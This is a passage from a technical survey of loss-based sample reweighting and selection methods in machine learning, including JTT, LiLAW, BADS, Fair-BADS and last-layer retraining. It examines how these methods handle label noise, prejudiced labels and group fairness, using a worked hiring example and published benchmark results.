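*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) introduced JTT, which gives extra weight to the examples that a first model gets wrong. That model trains only briefly and tends to rely on the easy cue, so its mistakes include many examples where the cue is misleading. CVaR DRO, which is closely related to Hashimoto and colleagues' method, minimises the average loss over the highest-loss examples, which make up a fixed fraction of the data. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

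| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| CVaR DRO | No | 75.9% | 64.4% | 68.0% | 60.5% |
| JTT | No | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

These gains probably overstate the benefit of raising weights. In the later comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, JTT clearly beat ordinary training only on CivilComments, where weighting by class did equally well. JTT also depends on group labels for tuning. When Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA.

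The first model's mistakes identify the neglected group only roughly. On Waterbirds, they included 87.5% of the images in the worst group, waterbirds on land. These images made up only 19% of the mistakes, though that is far more than their 1.2% share of the training data. When Liu and colleagues replaced every mistake with a random image from the same group, worst-group accuracy fell by 0.7 points. JTT therefore seems to work mainly by changing each group's total weight, and the choice of images within a group seems to matter little.

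For the six applicants, the methods assign these weights, with JTT counting each mistake five times:

| Applicant | Loss | Trimmed loss | BADS | Robust optimisation | Adversarial reweighting | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Group A | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Group A | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Group B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Dan (A, wrong label) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 5 |
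| Eva (B, correct label) | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 5 |

Raising the weights of misclassified examples can even correct for prejudiced labels. In the hiring file, 20 of group B's 30 suitable applicants are wrongly labelled, so ordinary training rejects all 30 and disagrees only with the 10 correct labels. If JTT counts those 10 five times each, they outweigh the wrong labels by 50 to 20, and the second model accepts all 30. BADS would lower the weights of the same 10 labels unless the reference set had already changed the model. JTT succeeds here because most of these applicants' labels are wrong. If recruiters had mislabelled only 5 of the 30, the first model would accept all 30 and disagree only with the 5 wrong labels, and counting those more than five times each would teach the second model to reject all 30.

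### LiLAW and weights that follow difficulty

Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues (2025), in *LiLAW*, do not commit to either reading of a high loss. Their method, Lightweight Learnable Adaptive Weighting, computes each weight from two numbers: p, the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, and m, the highest probability it gives to any label. An example is easy if the model confidently agrees with the label, hard if it confidently disagrees, and moderate if it is unsure. The weight adds a term for each case:

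w = s(α × p − m) + s(m − β × p) + exp(−(δ × p − m)² / 2)

Here s is the sigmoid, and α, β and δ are three learned numbers shared by all examples (this β is unrelated to the sparsity level). Training keeps α ≥ δ ≥ β ≥ 1.

The weights can favour either easy or hard examples. With α = 10, δ = 6 and β = 2, the applicant with a loss of 0.1 gets a weight of 1.29, while Dan and Eva each get 2.26. With α = 3, δ = 2 and β = 1, the same applicant gets 2.02, while Dan and Eva each get 1.90. Dan and Eva always have equal weights because the model gives them the same probabilities.

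After each training batch, LiLAW adjusts the three numbers to reduce the weighted loss on a validation batch. Smaller weights always reduce this loss, and the sparsity prior in BADS counters the same pressure toward smaller weights. A larger α always raises the first term, and a larger β always lowers the second. Apart from the effect of a small decay term, each update therefore lowers α and raises β until the constraint stops them, regardless of the validation labels. If all three numbers met at 3, the applicant with a loss of 0.1 would have a weight of 1.19 and Dan and Eva would each have 1.90, so LiLAW would favour hard examples.

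This follows from the published update rule, and it may explain one of the team's results. On photographs with 20% of the training labels wrong, LiLAW improved accuracy by between 0.56 and 0.67 points, whether none or 90% of the validation labels were wrong. Moturu and colleagues present this as robustness to noise, but it could also mean that the validation labels hardly affect the weights.

On Adult, LiLAW raised a small network's accuracy from 85.4% to 85.7%. The table shows its effect on gaps in the true positive rate. A negative number means the model found a smaller share of the group's high earners than of the comparison group's.

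| Group | Compared with | People in test set | Gap without LiLAW | Gap with LiLAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 3,232 | −0.052 | −0.025 |
| Black | White | 968 | −0.074 | −0.074 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | White | 331 | −0.031 | −0.018 |
| American Indian | White | 94 | +0.029 | −0.114 |
| Aged 65 or over | Aged 45–54 | 407 | −0.140 | −0.106 |

The gap halved for women but barely changed for Black people. The model had found a slightly larger share of American Indian high earners than of White ones, but with LiLAW it found a share 11 points smaller. That group is so small that a few predictions could account for the change. The published tables give no variation between runs, so even the improvement for women is uncertain. A proof that LiLAW can reduce disparities assumes that its weights improve the disadvantaged group's error rates more than the other group's, which is what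 needs to be shown.

A separate check suggests that LiLAW's "hard" term mostly finds wrong labels. The paper shows the 25 photographs with the highest values of this term, and all were mislabelled. In each case the model predicted the true class, yet the term adds weight to the wrong label.

In a test with half the labels wrong, the "hard" term distinguished a mislabelled photograph from a correct one about 97% of the time. Moturu and colleagues say the term also ranks difficult but correct photographs highly, citing an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.31. A perfect ranking would score almost exactly that if its order were reversed (1 − log 2, or 0.307), so the figure probably reflects a reversed sign. It does not measure how often the term confuses difficult but correct photographs with mislabelled ones.

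### What happens when high losses count as errors

*Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training* (Roh, Whang and colleagues, 2021) tests trimmed-loss selection on COMPAS, with gender as the group. In this dataset, the smallest combination of gender and label has the highest loss throughout training, so a rule that drops high-loss examples removes more from it than from any other combination.

The team flipped 10% of the training labels, chosen to do the most damage to accuracy, and tested on clean labels. Trimming raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.6% but also widened the equalized odds gap from 0.123 to 0.145. This gap is the largest difference between one gender's rate of positive predictions and the overall rate, among people with the same true label. The increase is about one standard deviation of ordinary training's results over five runs, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the team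 found the same pattern at other noise levels.

Trimming narrowed the gap in other tests. The gap fell from 0.668 to 0.573 on COMPAS when the flipped labels all came from one group, and from 0.557 to 0.424 on artificial data. Removing wrong labels helps fairness when those labels cause the disparity, and in the group-targeted test they caused much of it. Trimming is more likely to do harm when the wrong labels are elsewhere and a small group has high losses for other reasons.

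The same concern applies to training methods designed to tolerate label noise. Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, tested three such methods on CIFAR-10 photographs with randomly flipped labels. Inverted images served as the minority group and made up 30% of the data. One of the methods, DivideMix, uses the loss to decide which labels to trust.

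The measure was calibration, which is good when, for example, 70% of the images that a model scores at 0.7 are positive. For the majority, calibration stayed good as long as fewer than 25% of the labels were wrong. For the minority, it was sensitive to even low rates of label error. Ordinary training showed a similar difference on census data and online comments, so noise-robust training did not create the disparity, but it did protect the larger group better than the smaller one.

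In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess (2025) found a similar problem with defences against poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful training examples. Some of these defences remove suspicious examples using criteria much like those other methods use to find minorities. In one test, removing minority examples along with the poison lowered a measure of group robustness from 55% to 41%.

### What happens when high losses count as neglect

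For methods that raise weights, the problem is that a wrong label can make a majority example look like a member of the smallest group when the dataset has a misleading cue. Waterbirds has about 3,500 training images of land birds on land and only 56 of waterbirds on land. If 10% of the labels were wrong, about 350 land birds on land would be labelled "waterbird", compared with about 50 correctly labelled waterbirds on land. A model that relies on the background would predict "land bird" for nearly all of these images, contradicting their labels, and JTT would give them all the same extra weight.

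Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, measured the damage for two methods that retrain only a network's last layer. SELF retrains on the examples the network gets wrong, keeping those with the highest losses. RAD uses all the data but gives extra weight to the mistakes of a deliberately simple model. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at different rates of random label errors:

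| Method | No errors | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| SELF after relabelling | 92.7% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 82.4% |
| RAD after relabelling | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| Fixed group weights | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 84.8% |

SELF collapses because it retrains the last layer on the examples with the highest loss, and most of those have wrong labels. A more robust first model doesn't help, because its correct predictions on mislabeled examples still count as mistakes. Fixed group weights held up much better because they do not depend on the loss, although they require group labels.

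The relabelling step replaces each label with the majority label among its nearest neighbours in the network's internal representation. It worked well for Stromberg and colleagues, but they used representations from a network trained on clean labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benefit is much smaller when label errors affect the whole training process, and smaller still when the errors are concentrated in minority groups. Prejudice concentrates errors in this way. In the hiring file, two-thirds of the labels around each of group B's suitable applicants are wrong, so a vote among neighbours would also change the 10 correct labels to "unsuitable".

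Deliberate attacks exploit the same weakness. Panaitescu-Liess found that methods meant to help minorities also gave extra weight to examples planted by an attacker, which in one case raised the attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Panaitescu-Liess also proved that, under some assumptions, a standard rule for finding minority examples cannot distinguish them from planted ones. Combining group robustness methods with poisoning defences did not solve the problem.

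Adversarial reweighting copes better with outliers. Lahoti and colleagues randomly flipped labels in the Adult training data and compared their method with Hashimoto and colleagues'. The two performed almost equally well until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, when the performance of Hashimoto and colleagues' method fell sharply. But Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that neither method can distinguish errors on correctly labeled examples from errors on mislabeled ones. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can be both robust to bad data and fair to unknown groups, and they consider their method unsuitable for decisions on loans or admissions.

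Data pruning, which shrinks a dataset to save computation, involves the same choice. A common score, EL2N, measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from the recorded label early in training, and pruning usually keeps the examples with high scores. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) notes that earlier work hinted that pruning could reduce bias but tested only EL2N. It also describes DRoP, a pruning method that keeps more examples from difficult classes.

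EL2N is also good at finding wrong labels. When Moturu and colleagues tested it with half the labels wrong, it separated mislabelled photographs from correctly labelled ones about 92% of the time early in training. Keeping the highest-scoring examples in a noisy dataset would therefore preserve many of its errors, while removing those examples could also remove people like Eva.

### Separating the two cases

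Several researchers add information that the current loss does not contain, such as how the loss changes during training. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that wrong labels produce erratic losses, while losses for minority examples stay high. In its tests on CIFAR-10 with 10% and 20% of labels wrong, raising the weight of high-loss examples worked better than raising the weight of random ones. But the wrong labels were random and the dataset has no demographic groups, so the experiment offers little evidence that the method can distinguish a wrong label from a neglected group.

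Liu and colleagues' results also suggest that minority losses may not stay high once a method starts to act on them. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of CVaR DRO's highest losses swung between 1% and 10% during training. Raising a group's weight lowers its loss, and other examples then have the highest losses. JTT avoids this by fixing its list of mistakes in advance. When the list was updated during training, worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs and 88.6% with updates every 50. Losses caused by prejudice may be as steady as those caused by neglect, because the same kind of applicant repeatedly gets the same wrong label.

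The method can also limit how many examples it selects from each group. Roh and colleagues select low-loss examples but, within each label, cap each group's share of the selected examples. They raise the cap for a group the current model serves badly and lower it for the others. They also weight the selected examples so that each group counts as much as its cap allows.

Suppose the company keeps four of the six applicants and lets each group fill at most half of those places. It keeps the applicants with losses of 0.1 and 0.2 from group A and those with losses of 0.5 and 2.0 from group B. Eva stays and Dan is removed, but so is one correctly labelled applicant in group A. On COMPAS with 10% of labels flipped, this method had an equalized odds gap of 0.044 and an accuracy of 52.1%, compared with 0.145 and 53.6% for plain trimming. When the flips all came from one group, it reduced the gap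 from 0.573 to 0.084.

Group caps require group labels for the training data and an estimate of how many labels are wrong. They also limit how many of a group's examples are dropped, but not which ones. If the model has learned the recruiters' bias, group B's wrongly labeled examples have lower losses than its correctly labeled ones, so they are kept first.

A reference set that covers the minority can help identify the right individuals. Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, doesn't use the loss at all. It calculates the cheapest way to match the training data to a reference set with clean labels and known groups, in which small groups count for more. Matching two examples costs more the further apart their features are, and only examples with the same recorded label can match. Each training example gets a score c for how much the total cost would rise if that example counted for more. With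 equal starting weights, its new weight is

w ∝ exp(−c / τ)

where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. If the reference set includes a suitable applicant who trained through an apprenticeship, Eva has a close match and a low score. Dan resembles none of the suitable reference applicants, so his score is high. With scores of 0.5 and 2 and τ = 1, Eva's weight is 4.5 times Dan's.

Jo and colleagues report the highest worst-group accuracy on standard benchmarks, including tests with wrong labels concentrated in minority groups. The method still depends on the features it uses to measure distance. If those features mainly describe the background, a land bird on land mislabeled "waterbird" would count as a good match for the waterbirds on land in the reference set.

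*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) gives more direct evidence that a method can separate the two cases. Its method sets weights by their estimated effect on a carefully labelled set with known groups. When wrong labels were added to the rest of the training data, the method gave almost all mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero, and gave most correctly labelled minority examples higher weights than majority examples. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly.

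The remaining option is to have people check some of the labels. Adebayo and colleagues rank training examples by how much changing the label would affect a group's calibration or error rate. They report that this ranking was 10% to 40% better at finding examples that improve the measure than rankings based on the loss. They then relabel those examples automatically and fine-tune the model.

The company could ask its panel to reassess a random sample of high-loss records from each group. If 30 of 50 labels in a group's sample proved wrong, the true share among that group's high-loss records would probably be between 46% and 74%. If most of group A's high-loss labels were wrong and most of group B's were right, the company would have grounds to lower weights in group A and raise them in group B. The panel should also reassess some low-loss records. After ordinary training on the hiring file,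 the wrong labels of group B's suitable applicants have lower losses than the correct ones, so the panel could miss all 20 mistakes if it checked only high-loss records.

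## What the reference set contributes

The company could train a model on its panel's reassessed applications alone, or add many copies of them to the old file, instead of using them to guide the weights. If either worked as well as BADS, the benefit would come from the clean data, and the learned weights would add little.

### BADS against its own reference set

Xu and colleagues tested both alternatives in the digit experiment. One baseline trained on the reference set alone. The other added 100 copies of each of the 50 reference images to the 5,000 training images, which raised the fours' share of the combined data from 1% to 25%. Both baselines passed 90% accuracy, but BADS did better and learned faster.

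The team then repeated the test with 5, 10, 25 and 50 reference images per digit. With 5, only BADS and the bilevel method exceeded 90%. BADS stayed ahead at every size, but its lead shrank once the reference set was large enough. The sparsity level may explain this. It sets a target total weight of 25 for the training images, which outweighs the 10 reference images in the smallest set but is only a quarter of the 100 in the largest.

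WebNLG is a task of turning facts into text, scored here with BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written texts. BADS beat the copies by 2 BLEU points and equal weights by more than 5, so copying gave at least three-fifths of the improvement without learning any weights.

For the language model, the copies and a random subset of the training data also came close on some tests:

| Test | BADS | Training data plus copies of the reference set | Random subset plus reference set |
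|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.59 | 25.30 | 25.62 |
| ARC-challenge | 34.39 | 33.28 | 28.92 |
| ARC-easy | 67.00 | 65.15 | 66.75 |
| HellaSwag | 52.91 | 52.76 | 51.83 |

BADS scores best in every row, but its lead over the better alternative ranges from 0.15 to 1.11 points, and the table does not include the variation between runs.

The results on noisy photographs are harder to interpret. A model trained only on the 10,000 clean reference images should do equally well however noisy the training labels are. Xu and colleagues report that all methods reached about 80% with 20% noise, and that BADS beat the methods without data selection by 20 points with 80% noise. If both statements included the reference-only model, that model would have scored about 80% at both noise levels, and BADS would have scored nearly 100% with 80% noise. Presumably one of the statements leaves that model out.

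### Training directly on the clean labels

The closest independent test comes from language tasks. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used eight English datasets whose training labels came from simple rules, such as keyword matches, and compared several methods for coping with the resulting errors. One was L2R, the bilevel weighting method that Xu and colleagues compared with BADS.

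All the methods relied on a clean validation set, either to choose settings or to learn weights. When Zhu and colleagues trained directly on that set, the resulting model beat every specialised method in almost all cases. The advantage held with much less clean data. COSINE, one of the strongest methods, did better with fewer than 5 clean examples per class, but on most text classification tasks direct training outperformed it once there were about 10.

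A two-stage recipe trains on the rule-based labels with equal weights, then continues on the clean examples. When L2R and COSINE got the same second stage, this recipe matched or beat them on all eight datasets, even with 5 clean examples per class. L2R benefited least from the second stage, perhaps because it had already used the clean examples to set its weights.

These results don't transfer directly to BADS, which the study did not include. The team measured overall performance rather than gaps between groups, and the language model had already been trained on a large amount of text. A network without that training would probably learn less from ten examples per class. Still, the two-stage recipe takes so little computation that any weighting method with a reference set should have to beat it.

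### The missing baseline in Fair-BADS

Fair-BADS's main results table does not include a model trained only on the reference set. This comparison would be most informative on LFW-A at a bias of 0.4, where the Wasserstein version of Fair-BADS had an equal opportunity gap of 0.052 and an accuracy of 85.9%. If the reference-only model matched both figures, the weights and the alignment would be unnecessary. If it had an equally small gap but much lower accuracy, the fairness would be coming from the reference set and the accuracy from the biased training data. If its gap were much larger, that would be good evidence that Fair-BADS gets something useful from the biased data.

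The bilevel baseline in the table had a gap of 0.185, close to ordinary training's 0.192, which suggests that access to a reference set did not help much by itself. But a bilevel method uses the reference labels only to choose weights, while BADS and Fair-BADS also train the model on them. That difference could explain part of their smaller gaps. The size of the reference set would also matter, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it.

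### CLIP as a substitute

Zhang and colleagues also tried Fair-BADS without a reference set. They held out 1% of the training data and used predictions from CLIP in place of trusted labels. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions, so it can classify a face by checking whether a caption about a man or one about a woman fits better.

The reference loss becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions and CLIP's. If CLIP gives "man" a probability of 99%, the loss is about 1.2 for a model that gives it 60% and 0.14 for one that gives it 90%. Training therefore moves the model's predictions towards CLIP's, even when CLIP is wrong.

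The table shows the results on LFW-A at a bias of 0.4:

| Version of Fair-BADS | Accuracy: reference set | Accuracy: CLIP | Equal opportunity gap: reference set | Gap: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein | 85.9% | 84.7% | 0.052 | 0.095 |
| MMD | 85.0% | 84.6% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| f-divergence | 85.9% | 85.0% | 0.079 | 0.093 |

The Wasserstein version's gap nearly doubled, although it was still half that of ordinary training. With CLIP, the gaps had standard deviations of about 0.05 over three runs, so the increase is uncertain. At a bias of 0.2, ordinary training had a smaller equal opportunity gap (0.041) than the Wasserstein version with CLIP (0.049). Zhang and colleagues' statement that the method still outperforms all the baselines in accuracy and fairness is therefore not true of every measure.

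CLIP itself should have been one of the baselines. *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (Alonso-Fernandez, Hernandez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of CLIP on 11,299 frontal photographs. The weakest, an enlarged ResNet-50, identified gender correctly in 92.2% of them without extra training. The photographs differ from those in LFW-A, and Zhang and colleagues used a smaller ResNet-50. But if CLIP does nearly as well on LFW-A, it is more accurate than the model they trained with it.

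CLIP's accuracy also differs between men and women. The enlarged ResNet-50 correctly classified 94.9% of men and 89.7% of women. On crops that showed only the eyes, it correctly classified 99.0% of men and 33.9% of women, mainly because its scores for women had shifted towards "male". A new decision threshold changed these figures to 75.9% and 76.7%, but Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues needed labelled faces to set it, and the point of using CLIP was to avoid collecting those.

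*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports more favourable results for CLIP, which was over 99% accurate on gender and 95–96% accurate on race for 1,832 computer-generated faces. Those faces came from prompts that named a race and gender, so they may be unusually easy to classify. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes an earlier audit on real photographs, in which men appeared in about 64% of the images that CLIP retrieved for gender-neutral searches.

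Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues do not break down CLIP's errors by makeup, the attribute that defines the groups in LFW-A. If CLIP mistakes women for men more often when the women wear no makeup, its labels have the kind of group-dependent error that the reference set is meant to correct.

Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting under Label Noise?*, avoid clean labels altogether. They learn the weights from noisy reference labels but measure the reference loss by mean absolute error, which for two classes is 1 minus the probability of the recorded label. If L is the average loss on the true labels and a random share e of them is flipped, the expected loss is

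e + (1 − 2e) × L

As long as e is below one half, the model with the lowest loss on the noisy labels also has the lowest loss on the true ones. On benchmark datasets, their method did as well as methods that use clean samples. For group B's suitable applicants, however, e is two-thirds, which makes 1 − 2e negative, so a lower loss on the noisy labels would mean a worse model.

### Retraining only the last layer

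Last-layer retraining uses a reference set to refit only the final layer of a trained network, which takes little compute. The original version, deep feature reweighting, uses held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, asked how much of that labelling is necessary. The table shows worst-group accuracy:

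| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, balanced by class | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Last layer retrained, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Last layer retrained, balanced by class | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Last layer adjusted on a few selected examples | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Last layer retrained, balanced by group | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

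A few examples from the worst group made a large difference. The team started from a group-balanced set and replaced some of the worst group's examples with others from the same class. On average, the first quarter of the worst group's examples brought 67% of the total improvement. On CelebA, a quarter was 23 blond men instead of the full 92.

The selected examples in the fourth row are those on which the finished network and an earlier copy of it disagree most. Only these examples need labels. They make up less than 3% of the held-out data, and in some cases there are just 20 of them. The method still uses a small set of examples whose groups are known to choose its settings.

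LaBonte and colleagues also found an apparent "free lunch" when they trained on 95% of the training data and retrained the last layer on the other 5%, with the classes balanced both times. Worst-group accuracy rose by up to 17 points over training on all of it. They could not explain this gain, which occurred even though both parts had the same shortage of minority examples.

In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) traced most of the benefit of retraining to better group balance. They varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training and held-out data, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data, and it hurt when they were worse balanced. Its worst-group accuracy was close to that of ordinary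 training on data with the same ratio. The correlation between the two accuracies averaged above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, about 0.8 on MultiNLI and about 0.75 on CelebA.

Much of the gain from retraining the last layer came from a weak baseline. The earlier study had balanced classes by drawing examples from rare classes more often, which damages a fully trained network on CelebA and CivilComments, and retraining the last layer repaired that damage. On Waterbirds, the held-out images in the table came from a validation set with a better mix of groups.

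These results suggest that the composition of the reference set can matter more for BADS and Fair-BADS than the method that uses it. However, the results concern groups with too few examples, not prejudiced labels. Retraining the last layer also depends on what the frozen layers have learned. If training on the recruiters' labels made a network discard the signs of a good applicant from group B, a new final layer could not recover those signs.

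### What "fair" has to mean

Fair-BADS places two conditions on the reference set: labels depend only on features, and features are independent of group. Together these give every group the same share of positives, so they build in demographic parity. The conditions cannot hold literally for face photographs, because a photograph shows whether someone is wearing heavy makeup, and the features therefore reveal the group. In LFW-A the label is gender, so equal shares would require men to be as common among people wearing heavy makeup as among everyone else.

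A weaker standard is more realistic. Applicants with the same features should have the same chance of being labelled "suitable", whatever their group. The reference set should also contain enough applicants from every group, including its less typical members. If the company reassesses 50 random applications, it has an 8% chance of entirely missing a group that makes up 5% of the file. Suitable apprentices like Eva make up 2% of the file, and the chance of missing all of them is 36%.

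The company can reduce that risk by choosing whom to reassess. *Learning to Select Pivotal Samples for Meta Re-weighting* (2023) clusters the training examples without using clean labels, then selects a subset for people to label. The clusters may not match demographic groups, so the company would still have to check how well the subset covers each group.

Labels can meet this weaker standard and still be prejudiced. Suppose the panel marks down everyone who went to an evening college, and most evening students belong to group B. Applicants with the same features get the same label, but the penalty falls mostly on group B. The labels therefore also have to be accurate, and checking that requires evidence from outside the file, such as performance in a trial period open to all applicants.

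Zhang and colleagues do not say who would certify the reference set. The recruiters could not credibly do so, because the set is meant to correct their judgement. An independent auditor would need to know each applicant's group to check coverage, even if the people who assign the labels never see it. With 25 people per group and about 60% labelled suitable, the margin of error on the difference between groups is 27 percentage points, so the auditor could not rely on statistics alone. They would also have to examine how the panel reached its decisions and have a second panel repeat some of them.

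### When the reference labels share the bias

Suppose the reference set includes n suitable applicants from group B with the same features as the 30 in the file, and the panel labels a share r of them correctly. With the file's starting weights of 5 for "suitable" and 10 for "unsuitable", a flexible model gives these applicants a probability of

(5 + r × n) / (15 + n)

BADS discounts the incorrect labels once this probability exceeds one half. That takes 6 such applicants if the panel is always right, 9 if it is right 80% of the time, and 26 if it is right 60% of the time. If the panel is right half the time or less, no number is enough. If it is right one-third of the time, as the recruiters are, the probability stays at one-third however many applications it reviews, and BADS discounts the 10 correct labels.

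Zhu and colleagues observed a similar failure. When the validation labels came from the same rules as the training labels, every method, including L2R, barely improved on the rules. Using those labels to choose settings worked no better than choosing settings at random.

Their two-stage recipe also worked best when about half of the clean labels agreed with the rules, and much less well when more than 70% did. The company's reference set should therefore include people whose labels the panel overturned. Theory gives less guidance on how much error is tolerable. *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) lists the effect of the validation set's quality and bias among the questions researchers do not yet fully understand.

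## Whether a smaller gap leaves groups better off

Even with a sound reference set, a narrower gap between groups does not always mean that anyone is better off. In the company's test on 100 new applicants, each group had 30 suitable people. Any change that makes the model find equally many in both groups closes the equal opportunity gap:

| Outcome | Found in group A | Found in group B | Gap | Suitable applicants rejected |
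|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 27 | 15 | 40 points | 18 |
| Group B gains | 27 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| Both groups move | 21 | 21 | 0 | 18 |
| Group A loses | 15 | 15 | 0 | 30 |

A study that reports only the gap would rate the last three outcomes as equally good.

### Closing a gap from above

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses the term "levelling down" for closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off. Its example is a model that predicts lung cancer risk and misses more cases among Black patients. The developers can move some Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", which finds more cancers but raises more false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by moving some white patients to "low risk", but those patients then miss out on follow-up care without any benefit to Black patients.

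Fairness methods tend to narrow a gap by raising one group's rate and lowering the other's, because they search for the most accurate model that treats the groups equally. Changing a low-confidence prediction reduces accuracy only slightly, and both groups have such predictions. Raising the lower rate a little and lowering the higher rate a little therefore reduces accuracy less than raising the lower rate to match the higher one. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran a toolkit's sample code for Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, one group's rate rose and the other's fell. They also cite work by Zietlow and colleagues on image classifiers, in which most fairness methods narrowed the equal opportunity gap while finding fewer true positives in every group.

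Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found levelling down with group thresholds on four US census tasks. Thresholds fitted for equalized odds lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and in the worst-off combination of race and sex. Levelling down can also happen in deployed systems. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced to comply with a legal settlement. The system reduced the differences that the settlement measured, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer ads for opportunities.

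Sometimes one group can gain only if another loses. If the company can interview only 46 people, shortlisting more from group B means shortlisting fewer from group A. Mittelstadt and colleagues object to losses that help nobody. A strict egalitarian, who values equality for its own sake, could accept such losses, but most egalitarians also care about how well off people are.

To avoid such losses, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate for every group, such as finding 90% of suitable applicants. The company could meet that target by lowering group B's threshold and leaving group A's alone. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a theoretical model, where giving more importance to the worst-off group never lowers any group's acceptance rate, but giving more importance to the gap can lower the advantaged group's.

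### Missed cases in 3,000 simulations

Ionescu and colleagues measured who gains and who loses from Kamiran and Calders's weights when every label is correct. They simulated people with a group, three other features and a yes-or-no outcome, such as an illness. In group B, 10% of people had the outcome. In group A, the share was 7%, 10% or 13.5%, and group A made up 20% or 50% of the population, which gave six conditions.

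The team repeated each condition 3,000 times, with 7,000 people for training and 3,000 for testing. They trained six classifiers with and without the weights: two logistic regressions, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network.

The most troubling result came when group A was a minority with the higher prevalence. The table shows false negative rates for logistic regression:

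| | Minority (13.5% prevalence) | Majority (10% prevalence) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without weights | 30.7% | 41.0% | 10.3 points |
| With weights | 36.8% | 38.9% | 2.1 points |

The gap shrank by 8.2 points, and 74% of that came from the minority's rate going up. The weighted model missed about 82 more cases per 10,000 members of the minority. In a mixed population of 10,000, it would miss about 16 more cases in the minority and about 17 fewer in the majority. The total would hardly change, but the extra misses would fall on the minority, which is a quarter the size of the majority.

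The minority's false negative rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points across all six classifiers. Overall accuracy did not reveal this increase, since it changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier and condition. With the decision tree, the groups' rates differed by only 0.3 points before weighting and by 4.3 points in the opposite direction afterward.

The same weights helped a minority group when its prevalence was lower than the majority's. The minority's false negative rate fell by 11.2 points, while the majority's rose by 2.0. When both groups had the same prevalence, the weights made almost no difference.

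### Why a small group bears most of the cost

The formula explains this pattern. A person's weight simplifies to the label's share of the whole population divided by its share of the person's group. In the example above, 10.7% of the whole population has the outcome. The minority's positive examples therefore get a weight of 0.107 / 0.135 = 0.79, and its negative examples get 0.893 / 0.865 = 1.03. Dividing the first by the second shows that the weights multiply every minority member's odds of a positive label by 0.77. In logarithms,

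shift in log-odds = log-odds of overall prevalence − log-odds of group prevalence

This is −0.26 for the minority and +0.08 for the majority. Both groups move to the overall prevalence, which is close to the majority's own because most people belong to that group. The minority therefore covers 78% of the distance between the two groups' prevalences. The shifts have the same effect on decisions as raising the minority's threshold from 0.50 to 0.57 and lowering the majority's to 0.48.

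| Group with the higher prevalence | Prevalence: this group | Prevalence: other group | Shift in log-odds | Rise in false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the population | 13.5% | 10% | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5% | 10% | −0.16 | 3.6 points | 48 |
| 50% | 10% | 7% | −0.18 | 5.3 points | 53 |
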